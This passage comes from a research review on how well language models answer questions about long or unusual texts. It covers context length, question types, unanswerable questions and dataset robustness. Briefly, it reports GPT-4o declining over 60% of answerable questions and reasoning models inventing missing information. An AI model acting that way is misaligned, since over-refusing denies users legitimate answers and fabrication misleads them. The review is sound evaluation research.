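Masked tokens get no attention, so they only increase the distance between the evidence and the question. Putting the spaces before the evidence keeps that distance the same as in the short version, but the spaces still compete for attention. It also moves the evidence and question later in the context, but the move itself doesn't affect attention because both models use RoPE, in which attention depends on how far apart two tokens are and not on their absolute positions.

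"Length itself" covers at least two effects, distance and competition, and these experiments suggest that either can lower accuracy without the other. On VarSum, distance lowered both models' accuracy more than competition did. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell by 19 to 21 points with distance, competition or both. If the two effects were independent, together they should lower accuracy more than either does alone. They may share a cause that none of the three versions isolates.

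Du and colleagues connect their results with an explanation from earlier work, that the training data has a position bias. If evidence is rarely far from the question in training, a model has few examples from which to learn to connect the two over long distances.

Both open models are small and predate 2025. With spaces as filler, the larger commercial models in the study lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o stayed at 100% on VarSum and lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 also stayed at 100% on VarSum, lost 3.9 points on MMLU and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The results for a Claude model are unusable because the paper prints identical figures for two tasks. The researchers didn't run the recitation check on these models, which sometimes refused to recite from long inputs.

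### Reciting the evidence before answering

If a longer context lowers accuracy even when a model can find the evidence, then extracting the evidence and discarding the rest should help. Du and colleagues therefore first ask the model to copy out the relevant parts of the context, then give it a new, short prompt containing only this copy and the question.

The table shows Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with essays as filler.

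| Filler tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Recite first | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Reciting first raises accuracy by 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens and by about 5.6 points without filler, so some of its benefit doesn't come from shortening the context. But it also reduces the accuracy lost between the shortest and longest contexts from 35.1 points to 9.5, which is good evidence that prompt length caused most of that loss.

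The method helped much less on RULER, a benchmark for long contexts. In two of its tasks, the model answers questions from a collection of documents, which makes them closer to ordinary reading comprehension. One question asks what type of film both *500 Years Later* and *Manson* are, and answering it takes two documents. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Task | Method | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
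|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | Direct answer | 90.4 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| QA1 | Recite first | 92.2 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| QA2 | Direct answer | 71.2 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| QA2 | Recite first | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.4 |

Reciting first improves accuracy by at most 4 points, on QA2 at 32,000 tokens, and it barely reduces the effect of length. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o loses 8.0 points on QA2 when it answers directly and 7.8 when it recites first. On QA1, it loses more when it recites first.

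GPT-4o's loss here more likely comes from copying the wrong documents, or not all the right ones, when there are more to choose from than from the length of the prompt. If long prompts were the main problem, the two-step method should have removed most of the loss, because the second prompt is short. The open models did worse with recitation than without it on RULER, and Du and colleagues attribute this to failures to find the evidence. Recitation only works for models that can already find the evidence.

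### Longer contexts with more documents

In practice, people lengthen contexts by adding documents, not spaces. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on document collections of 32,000 tokens, 26 of those models on 128,000 and 11 on 200,000. Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so every question has a known answer and no model can have seen the documents in training.

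When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Only one model improved, and it scored below 30% at both lengths. The table shows overall accuracy for some of the others.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
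| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | – |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 79.4 | 59.6 | 51.5 |

A model's ranking at one context length does not reliably predict its ranking at another. GLM 4.5 ranks first of 35 models at 32,000 tokens but fourth at 128,000. Llama 3.1 405B has about a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3 4B and starts five points ahead of it, but falls slightly behind as the context grows. GLM 4.6's accuracy declines moderately up to 128,000 tokens, then collapses at a longer length that the model officially supports.

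These losses don't isolate the effect of length, because a longer collection also contains more documents of the same kind, with more names and figures that are easy to confuse. Questions that involve several documents also become harder. For example, finding a total may require adding up three invoices in a small collection and twenty in a large one.

Roig scores questions about single documents separately from questions that combine several documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on multi-document questions. Its accuracy on both kinds was nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, so the extra loss of about 21 points probably comes from having to collect and combine more evidence.

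Other questions ask about people or things that don't appear in any document, so the correct response is to say that the information isn't there. GLM 4.6 invented an answer to 7.0% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and 71.6% at 200,000, which explains part of its sharp drop in accuracy. But its accuracy on single-document questions also fell, to about 58%.

Some of the loss occurs because models more often repeat themselves until they reach the output limit in long contexts, not because they fail to understand the text. At 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses when the program always chose the most probable next token, but in only 2.1% when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two researchers could therefore measure different effects of length for the same model just because they used different settings for choosing tokens.

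### The full context against the evidence alone

Giving a model the same questions with only the evidence helps show how much the rest of the context lowers accuracy. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, did this with five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, and also asked each question without any context. The table gives F1 on versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset whose questions need several passages.

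| Model | HotpotQA: no context | HotpotQA: full context | HotpotQA: evidence only | 2Wiki: no context | 2Wiki: full context | 2Wiki: evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.1 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 18.6 | 54.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 27.4 | 56.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 29.1 | 66.8 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.2 | 64.9 | 76.1 | 28.2 | 47.2 | 72.5 |
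| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 35.2 | 74.4 | 83.0 | 27.8 | 62.5 | 79.9 |

Adding the other passages to the evidence lowered scores by 3 to 12 points on HotpotQA and 17 to 25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. We need the evidence-only scores to tell how much of a model's low score on 2WikiMultiHopQA comes from the long context and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

Xia also expresses the result as the share of the possible benefit that a model gets from the evidence in its full context. If $S_{\text{none}}$, $S_{\text{full}}$ and $S_{\text{evidence}}$ are the scores under the three conditions, this share is

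$$R = \frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{evidence}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

For Qwen2.5-14B, the $R$ calculated from the table is 0.94 on HotpotQA and 0.62 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The paper's figures, 0.91 and 0.61, are averages over groups of questions. $R$ subtracts the no-context score because models can answer some questions from their training alone. A model that made no use of the context would still score between 19 and 35 F1 here, but its $R$ would be 0.

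The full contexts contain both more text and more distractors than the evidence alone, so this comparison can't separate the two. A second experiment looks better suited to measuring the effect of length. Xia generated 3,200 questions with contexts of four lengths and placed the evidence in each tenth of the context equally often. These are the average values of $R$:

| Model | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
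|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

The large drop in $R$ may come from truncated prompts rather than from length itself. For Qwen2.5-14B, multiplying $R$ by the context length gives about 4,800 tokens at 8K, 4,800 at 16K and 5,200 at 32K. We would expect such similar products if the software cut off all but the last 5,000 or so tokens of each prompt.

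The results for different evidence positions fit this explanation too. The last 5,000 tokens of a 32,000-token context cover its final tenth and about half of the tenth before. At this length, both Qwen models had an $R$ of 1.000 when the evidence was in the final tenth, 0.43 and 0.50 when it was in the tenth before, and close to 0 everywhere else. The same explanation would also explain why models from two different families have almost the same score at 16K and 32K. By contrast, Bernardelle and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-32B was accurate at nearly all positions in contexts of 16,384 tokens.

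Xia set the input limit to 32,768 tokens and left the 32K contexts out of the main comparison because instructions and context together might exceed that limit. This precaution wouldn't help if prompts were cut off at around 5,000 tokens, and Xia reports no check in the main text that the models received whole prompts. A strong preference for recent text could in principle produce the same numbers. Until someone rules out a cut-off, these figures are weak evidence about the effect of length. A cut-off would affect the results on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA only if their contexts were also longer than the cut-off.

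### Near-perfect scores at a million characters

The most recent evidence suggests the opposite. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested newer models on contexts of 10,000 to a million characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each context is a list of one-sentence facts from a pool of 66,834, all unrelated except for two. One of those two might be that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and the other that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question is then which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai launched.

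GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters. Each score comes from 100 trials, with new filler and randomly placed facts each time. That is enough trials to detect losses as large as those of Llama-3.1-8B, though a loss of a few points could go unnoticed.

The test requires two pieces of evidence, and its longest contexts are several times the 30,000 tokens of filler that Du and colleagues used. So neither a long context nor the need to combine two distant facts is enough to cause a large drop in accuracy for these two models.

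But the test is easy in other ways. The researchers made sure that the filler facts couldn't be confused with the two relevant ones, and "smart wearable" and "based in Mumbai" appear in both the question and the evidence. A model can find the evidence by matching these words and ignore the rest. And when a model scores close to 100%, the test may be too easy for a moderate loss of ability to cause wrong answers.

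*NoLiMa*, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, prevents models from finding the evidence by matching its words to those in the question. Banerjee and colleagues used some of its questions in a second test. One question is which character can't eat brandade, and the evidence is a sentence in which Stuart mentions being vegan for years. Connecting the two requires knowing that brandade is a fish dish and that vegans don't eat fish. The filler is text from books, again up to a million characters long.

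This test was harder. One prompt asked only for the answer, and another also asked for the numbers of the lines supporting it. In contexts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for line numbers raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points. A model that gained 19 points must have answered at most 81% of the questions correctly with the simpler prompt. On the list of facts, asking for line numbers made no difference because the models already answered almost every question correctly.

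Asking for line numbers, like Du and colleagues' recitation method, makes the model locate the evidence explicitly, but unlike recitation, it leaves the long context in place. If it still helps, part of the problem in these contexts is probably that models don't search for the evidence thoroughly enough when they only have to give an answer.

The researchers also made a version in which the context states that brandade contains fish, so that the model needs two sentences from the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence in at least 95% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character in 64.6% of cases but the one about the food in only 21.4%. It may have noticed the sentence about the food but seen no need to cite it because it already knew what brandade contains.

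### Natural documents

Banerjee and colleagues also used real documents. In one test, each question needs two to four facts from different news articles, and the context contains all of those articles plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens on average. In the other, each question is about one of eleven research papers, and the model has to identify the paper from an author's name or a few words of the title. These contexts have a median length of only 32,000 characters.

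| Model | News: answer only (%) | News: answer with line numbers (%) | Research papers: average grade (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 86 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 82 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 78 | 0.66 |

The news scores are based on 50 questions, so they are uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. For the research papers, GPT-5 graded each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The table covers the 38 questions that the papers answer.

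GPT-5 does far better on a list of facts with a million characters than on research papers with about 32,000. The task evidently matters more than the length of the text. But we can't tell from these results whether length matters as well, because the researchers tested each set of documents at only one length and didn't give the models the evidence alone. If GPT-5 got only the relevant paragraphs, its grade might stay at 0.61, or it might rise to 0.9 because the long context had been lowering its accuracy.

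Asking for line numbers didn't help every model. On 200 news questions, it left the open model GLM-5.2's accuracy at about 88%, but reduced GPT-OSS-120B's from 75% to 54% and the smaller Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's from 75.5% to 48.2%. The last two models apparently had trouble answering and citing at the same time.

An experiment on how length affects current models would combine the designs described so far. It would use questions about natural documents and give each model the evidence alone, with blank filler, and with related documents, at several lengths. Comparing accuracy on the evidence alone and with blank filler would measure the effect of length itself, and comparing blank filler with related documents of the same length would measure the effect of distractors. Asking the model to recite the evidence would show whether it could still find it. Du and colleagues did most of this, but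 with small models and mostly with problems other than reading comprehension.

### Is it better to shorten the context?

Developers often avoid long contexts by using a retrieval program to select only the most promising passages for the model. This shortens the context and removes distractors, but it can also remove evidence.

On HotpotQA, all five models Xia tested did worse with three retrieved chunks of text than with the full context. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 59.0 F1 with the three chunks and 73.3 with the full context. Its score rose only to 66.3 when it was given sixteen chunks from a better retrieval program.

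Banerjee and colleagues found that, for 2,255 questions about the news articles, the ten best chunks retrieved contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of its 50 questions correctly with ten chunks and 82% with the long context. This comparison favours the long context, because the researchers made sure it contained all the evidence, while the retrieval program had to search 609 articles. With the research papers, both methods used the same eleven papers, and all five commercial models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher on answerable questions with the long context.

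Whether retrieval is worthwhile therefore depends on how often it keeps all the evidence. Call this share $c$. Let $a_{\text{long}}$ be the model's accuracy with the full context, $a_{\text{short}}$ its accuracy with a short context that contains all the evidence, and $a_{\text{missing}}$ its accuracy when some evidence is missing. Retrieval gives the higher accuracy if

$$c\,a_{\text{short}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{missing}} > a_{\text{long}}$$

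With the long context, GPT-5 answered 82% of the questions on the news articles correctly. If it would answer 95% correctly with all the evidence in a short context and 40% with some of it missing (the 95% and 40% are invented), retrieval would have to find all the evidence for more than 76% of questions to beat the long context. On the 50 news questions, retrieving 100 chunks found all the evidence for 64% and retrieving 200 chunks found it for 90%, but 200 chunks are almost as long as the full context.

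## Which kinds of question do models answer less reliably?

A question can be unusual for a model because of its type, its wording or the kind of reading it requires.

- *A type that is rare in training.* In the original SQuAD, every question has its answer in the paragraph. A model trained on it has never met a question like "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" about a paragraph that mentions the treaty but doesn't name it.
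- *A wording the model hasn't met.* "Who really was the Norse leader" asks for the same thing as "Who was the Norse leader", but a training set may contain very few questions with "really" in them.
- *A question that surface cues can't answer.* Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, use a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. A model may find where she went just by looking for a place. But to say what would have happened if her mother had been awake, it has to imagine a different situation.

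A question is *hard* if surface cues aren't enough to answer it, and *unfamiliar* if its type or wording is rare. A question can be one without being the other. More training examples should help with unfamiliar questions, since Lyu and colleagues' models learned each question type mainly from examples of that type, but they may help much less with hard ones.

### Easy and hard subsets in 2018

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) looked for hard questions in 12 datasets. They used two neural networks of the time, BiDAF for questions where the model extracts an answer from the passage or writes its own, and the Gated-Attention Reader for multiple-choice questions.

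One of the two tests applied to each question gave the model only the first few words. Given only the word "When" from a SQuAD question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, BiDAF still answered "November 2014", the only date in the passage. Across SQuAD, its F1 was 77.2 with the full question, 44.6 with the first four words and 14.9 with only the first word.

The other test checked whether the sentence in the context that shares the most words with the question contains the answer. It does for 76.3% of SQuAD questions.

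A question counted as hard if the model scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. The scores below are F1 for the first five datasets, ROUGE-L for the next two and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | All questions | Hard subset | Hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 45.2 | 15.7 |
| AddSent (SQuAD with distracting sentences added) | 50.4 | 23.4 | 25.4 |
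| NewsQA | 56.4 | 40.9 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 32.5 | 59.8 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 2.6 | 36.9 |
| MS MARCO | 36.4 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| NarrativeQA | 43.7 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 4.3 | 62.4 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| ARC Easy | 43.9 | 20.6 | 53.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.1 | 15.6 | 66.4 |

(The sizes of the two ARC subsets can't be right if the other figures are. Only 51.3% and 65.2% of the questions have their answer outside the most similar sentence, which is less than the share that supposedly meets both conditions.)

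Part of the drop comes from how the researchers chose the questions. On all five multiple-choice datasets, the model did worse on the hard subset than random guessing, which would score 50% on MCScript and 25% on the others. Failure to understand the questions can't explain scores below chance, but the hard subset contains only questions that the same kind of model got wrong when it saw just two words of each. If the model had given the same answers with the full questions, it would have scored 0 on this subset. On MCTest, its accuracy was 33.9% with two words and 34.3% with the full question, so the rest of the question hardly changed its accuracy.

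The most-similar-sentence test doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it gives a fairer comparison. On SQuAD, BiDAF scored 80.6 when the answer was in the most similar sentence and 66.4 when it wasn't. This 14-point gap is large, but much smaller than the 32-point gap between the hard subset and the whole test set. The gap was 20 points on TriviaQA and 6 on NewsQA. It disappeared on QAngaroo, even though QAngaroo has one of the two largest drops in the table.

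### Are the hard questions harder for people?

Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. In SQuAD, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the usable easy questions and 22% of the usable hard ones, while 23% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones required common sense or outside knowledge. Hard questions required information from several sentences more often than easy ones in 10 of the 12 datasets, but not in SQuAD. The researchers didn't measure human accuracy on the two subsets.

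These differences suggest that people would also find the hard questions somewhat harder. But some of the hard questions are flawed, and better reading wouldn't help a model do well on them. In ARC Easy, nine of the 30 hard questions couldn't be answered from the context, compared with one of the 30 easy ones. In SQuAD, four hard questions and one easy question had several correct answers or no clear one.

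Questions can also be hard for a model even when their type is familiar from training. If SQuAD's training set has the same mix as its development set, about 13,750 of the 87,599 training questions are hard by this definition. That is more than enough to make the type familiar, but BiDAF still did badly on such questions.

### Changing the wording of a question

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested unfamiliar wording more directly. They trained BERT-base on five datasets, including QuAC, a set of questions from conversations, and SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD. They then altered the test questions, for example by adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb. The table shows the F1 scores.

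| Dataset | Original question | Filler word added | First word only | No question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 16.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 52.3 |

Adding one filler word lowered scores by two to six points. The word doesn't change the answer, so people should hardly notice it. The loss is a good example of a weakness specific to the model.

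On Natural Questions, models can partly guess what is being asked without seeing the question, because a simple rule that returns the first person for "who", the first date for "when" and so on scores 35.9. The score of 49.5 without questions on SQuAD 2.0 is explained instead by the half of its development questions that have no answer, since a model that declines every question scores 50.1.

Sen and Saffari scored the negated questions against the original answers, so a low score is good. A model that gives the same answer to "Who was the Norse leader" and "Who wasn't the Norse leader" is not taking the negation into account. The Natural Questions model kept 94% of its original score. The SQuAD 2.0 model seems to handle negation almost perfectly, but it could have learned to decline questions containing "n't" or "never", because 85% of its training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with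 "never" have no answer.

Sen and Saffari also corrupted the training data by replacing the correct answers to some answerable questions with random pieces of the same context. When they did this to 90% of the answerable questions, the SQuAD model's F1 on answerable questions fell from 78.5 to 32.1, while the TriviaQA model's fell from 46.8 to 0. They conclude that some SQuAD questions must be trivial to answer. That may be true, but the model still had about 8,700 correct examples to learn from, and the random answers had no consistent pattern for it to learn instead. The experiment therefore suggests that SQuAD is easy to learn from few examples, not that the model can answer without reading.

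The SQuAD model lost 4.6 points when half of the answers were wrong, less than the 6.1 points it lost when a single filler word was added. Sen and Saffari measured the two losses on different sets of questions, so the comparison is only rough.

Models still often get negated questions wrong. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

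The test covers general knowledge, logic and images, so it doesn't measure reading comprehension alone. People also rarely ask what is *not* the capital of a country, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. Taken literally, though, the question is very easy, since almost any city other than the capital is a correct answer.

### Questions without an answer

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know* because a model trained on the original SQuAD only has to choose the part of the paragraph most likely to be the answer, without checking whether the paragraph answers the question. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. For example, the wrong answer to a question about a 1937 treaty is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a law from 1940.

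They read 100 of the new questions to see why they had no answer:

| Reason | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The paragraph doesn't say, for various other reasons | 24 |
| The question swaps a name, number or date | 21 |
| The question uses an opposite, such as "decline" for "spread" | 20 |
| The question conflicts with something the paragraph says | 15 |
| The question adds or removes a negation | 9 |
| The question sets a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets | 4 |
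| The paragraph does answer the question | 7 |

The best model they tested scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, while the same kind of model scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. The human scores were 89.5 and 91.2. The new questions thus made the test much harder for the model but barely harder for people. (The human scores aren't fully comparable, because the one for SQuAD 2.0 combines several people's answers and the older one comes from one person per question.)

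A third of the model's training questions had no answer, so unfamiliarity with such questions doesn't explain its low score. However, the proportion was higher in the test set, at about half. This difference matters because models of this kind need a threshold for declining to answer. BERT, for example, compares the score of its best span with that of the marker token, as in Alberti and colleagues' windows. Devlin and colleagues let it answer only if the span's score is higher by more than a set threshold, which they chose to maximize F1 on the development set. A threshold that works well when half of the questions have no answer may make the model decline too often when nearly all of them can be answered.

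According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 passed the human score in March 2019, ten months after the benchmark came out.

### Do current models decline?

In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave language models 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and told them to return an empty answer if the passage didn't support one. They also trained three of the models on 87,000 other SQuAD 2.0 questions.

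| Model | Unanswerable questions answered (%) | The same, after training on SQuAD 2.0 (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | – | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3 | – | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 11.9 | 2.1 |

The last column is for the models without the extra training. All five rarely declined a question that had an answer, but they differed widely in how often they answered a question that had none.

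The two commercial models may be even better than the table suggests. Sekharan and colleagues used another language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check whether the passage supported these supposedly wrong answers, without telling it that the questions were meant to be unanswerable. It classified 385 of Claude's 426 answers and 517 of Gemini's 564 as supported. If it was right, most of these errors are mistakes in the dataset. This is possible, since about 350 of the 5,010 unanswerable questions would have an answer at the 7% rate found in the 2018 sample. But the crowdworkers wrote the questions so that a wrong answer would look plausible, and GPT-6 Luna may have made the same mistakes as Claude and Gemini. Sekharan and colleagues don't treat its verdicts as proof. Having people check a few hundred of the answers would help show whether it was right.

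After training, Llama 3 8B answered about an eighth of the unanswerable questions, down from half, so much of its problem was probably unfamiliarity with this kind of task. But it may also have learned the crowdworkers' habits, such as their use of "never". If 350 of the questions labelled unanswerable do have an answer, then the trained Llama 3.3 70B, which answered only 270, must have received credit for declining at least 80 of them.

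Training doesn't always work this well. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and Llama models trained on selected SQuAD 2.0 questions declined to answer only 71.6% and 73.0% of the unanswerable ones, respectively.

SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018, so current models may have seen its questions before. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *RefusalBench* by creating new unanswerable questions. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly, and used language models to alter the question or the context. One alteration makes the context give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Since the models could answer the originals, new errors should come from the alterations.

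The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. On a similar test with several documents, the best result was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%. These figures understate how often models declined unanswerable questions, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, such as a contradiction or missing information. GPT-4o, for instance, declined all but 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but often gave the wrong reason. Its bigger problem was that it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, which a test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown.

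Extra training in reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, to compare two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models correctly declined 24% less often on average. In some cases they invented the missing information, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Larger models weren't noticeably better than smaller ones, but telling models in the prompt when not to answer helped.

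Most of these 20 datasets don't test reading comprehension, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more recent, but they come from short Wikipedia paragraphs. In Roig's much longer document collections, some models invented answers far more often as the context grew. There is still little evidence on how the newest models perform on long, natural documents.

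### Comparing, counting and combining facts

Recent tests that separate question types disagree on which are hardest. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) asked models about collections of social media posts. Models did well at identifying whether a certain kind of content was present, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.89. On comparison questions, commercial models scored about 0.55 and open models 0.49 to 0.53. Models also did badly at counting and calculation, but the test measures these by the size of the error, so we can't tell from the scores how much harder they are than comparison.

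By contrast, comparison questions were the easiest type for Llama-3.1-70B in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). This study used 2WikiMultiHopQA and scored the links between the model's reasoning steps instead of its final answers. The model got 0.976 out of 1 on comparisons that need two separate facts, and 0.634 on questions that need a chain of facts. On questions that combine both, such as which of two films has the older director, it got only 0.308. A "comparison" question can require looking up two facts or weighing up hundreds of posts, so a score on one kind is weak evidence about the other.

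The number of reasoning steps in a question may matter more than its type, but the two are hard to separate in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), which uses questions about health records. Accuracy fell from 30.6% on one-step questions to 17.6% on four-step questions. However, 97% of the one-step questions ask for a fact, while 77% of the four-step questions require a longer answer, so the type of question could explain the drop.

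Looking at one type at a time helps separate the two:

| Question type | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30.3% of 108 | 10.0% of 20 | – | – |
| Comparison | – | 50.0% of 16 | 26.7% of 30 | 20.0% of 20 |

Within both types, accuracy falls as the number of steps increases. After adjusting for type, each extra step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.57. Type also matters, since the models correctly answered half of the 16 two-step comparisons but only a tenth of the 20 two-step factual questions. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

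Models don't always score lower on questions that take more steps. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a test on long documents with text and images, strong models did about as well on questions with three or more steps as on those with two, and Gemini scored lower on one-step questions than on two-step ones. In *ResearchQA* (2026), a test on scientific papers, the eight systems differed most on questions that require combining several passages. Their factual accuracy scores on these questions ranged from 4.4 to a perfect 5 out of 5, while every system scored at least 4.8 on simple lookups.

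There is especially little evidence on "why" and "how" questions. The closest recent results come from *AgentHop* (2026), which had 19 models search scientific papers for answers. The models averaged 57.1% on questions about methods and 53.1% on questions about the researchers' motives. This suggests that "why" questions are only slightly harder than "how" questions, but a wrong answer may also mean that the model didn't find the right paper.

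These breakdowns compare models with each other, not with people, so the small gap between questions about methods and questions about motives is hard to interpret. If human readers hypothetically scored 80% on both, the models would be about equally far behind on each. If people instead scored 70% on methods and 90% on motives, the models would be behind by 13 points on methods and 37 on motives, and "why" questions would be a serious weakness despite the models' nearly equal scores.

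## Is testing on a different dataset enough to show robustness?

Researchers have to suspect that answer position or negation matters before they can measure its effect. A more common test of robustness, which doesn't require such a suspicion, is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Researchers expect a model that depends on peculiarities of the first dataset to do badly on the second.

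### New test sets for SQuAD

By 2020, researchers had been submitting models to SQuAD's public leaderboard for almost four years, and the best F1 scores were more than 40 points above the first baseline. Some of this progress could have been false, because researchers who keep whichever models do best on one fixed test set may end up with models that happen to suit those particular questions. This problem is called *adaptive overfitting*.

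To check for it, Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure for making SQuAD, giving crowdworkers the same instructions and interface. They collected 7,938 questions about other Wikipedia articles and about 10,000 each about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then tested more than 100 models from the ranking on these sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

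The researchers found no sign of adaptive overfitting. As models' scores on the old test questions rose, their scores on new Wikipedia questions rose too, almost in a straight line, with an average difference of 1.5 points. If newer models had only adapted to the old questions, their scores on the new ones should have levelled off. The top model, a version of XLNet, lost 2.7 points on the new questions, while a much older model, BiDAF, lost only 0.7. But the researchers' own score also fell by 2.7, so the new questions are probably just slightly harder for anyone who scores near the top.

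Changing the source of the text had a much larger effect:

| New test set | Average loss, models (F1 points) | Average loss, people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People lost at most 3 points, so unclear or faulty questions can't explain most of the loss on Reddit and Amazon.

Miller and colleagues also checked whether a different mix of questions caused the drops, by reweighting the models' scores as shown earlier for SQuAD and NewsQA. The new mix of answer types explained only a small part of the drops, and the new mix of reasoning types explained almost none. The models mostly did worse on the same kinds of question. It is still unclear why product reviews are so much harder for them than news. The researchers matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's, so length isn't the reason, but their results also don't show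 how the models perform on longer texts.

### Do better models stay better?

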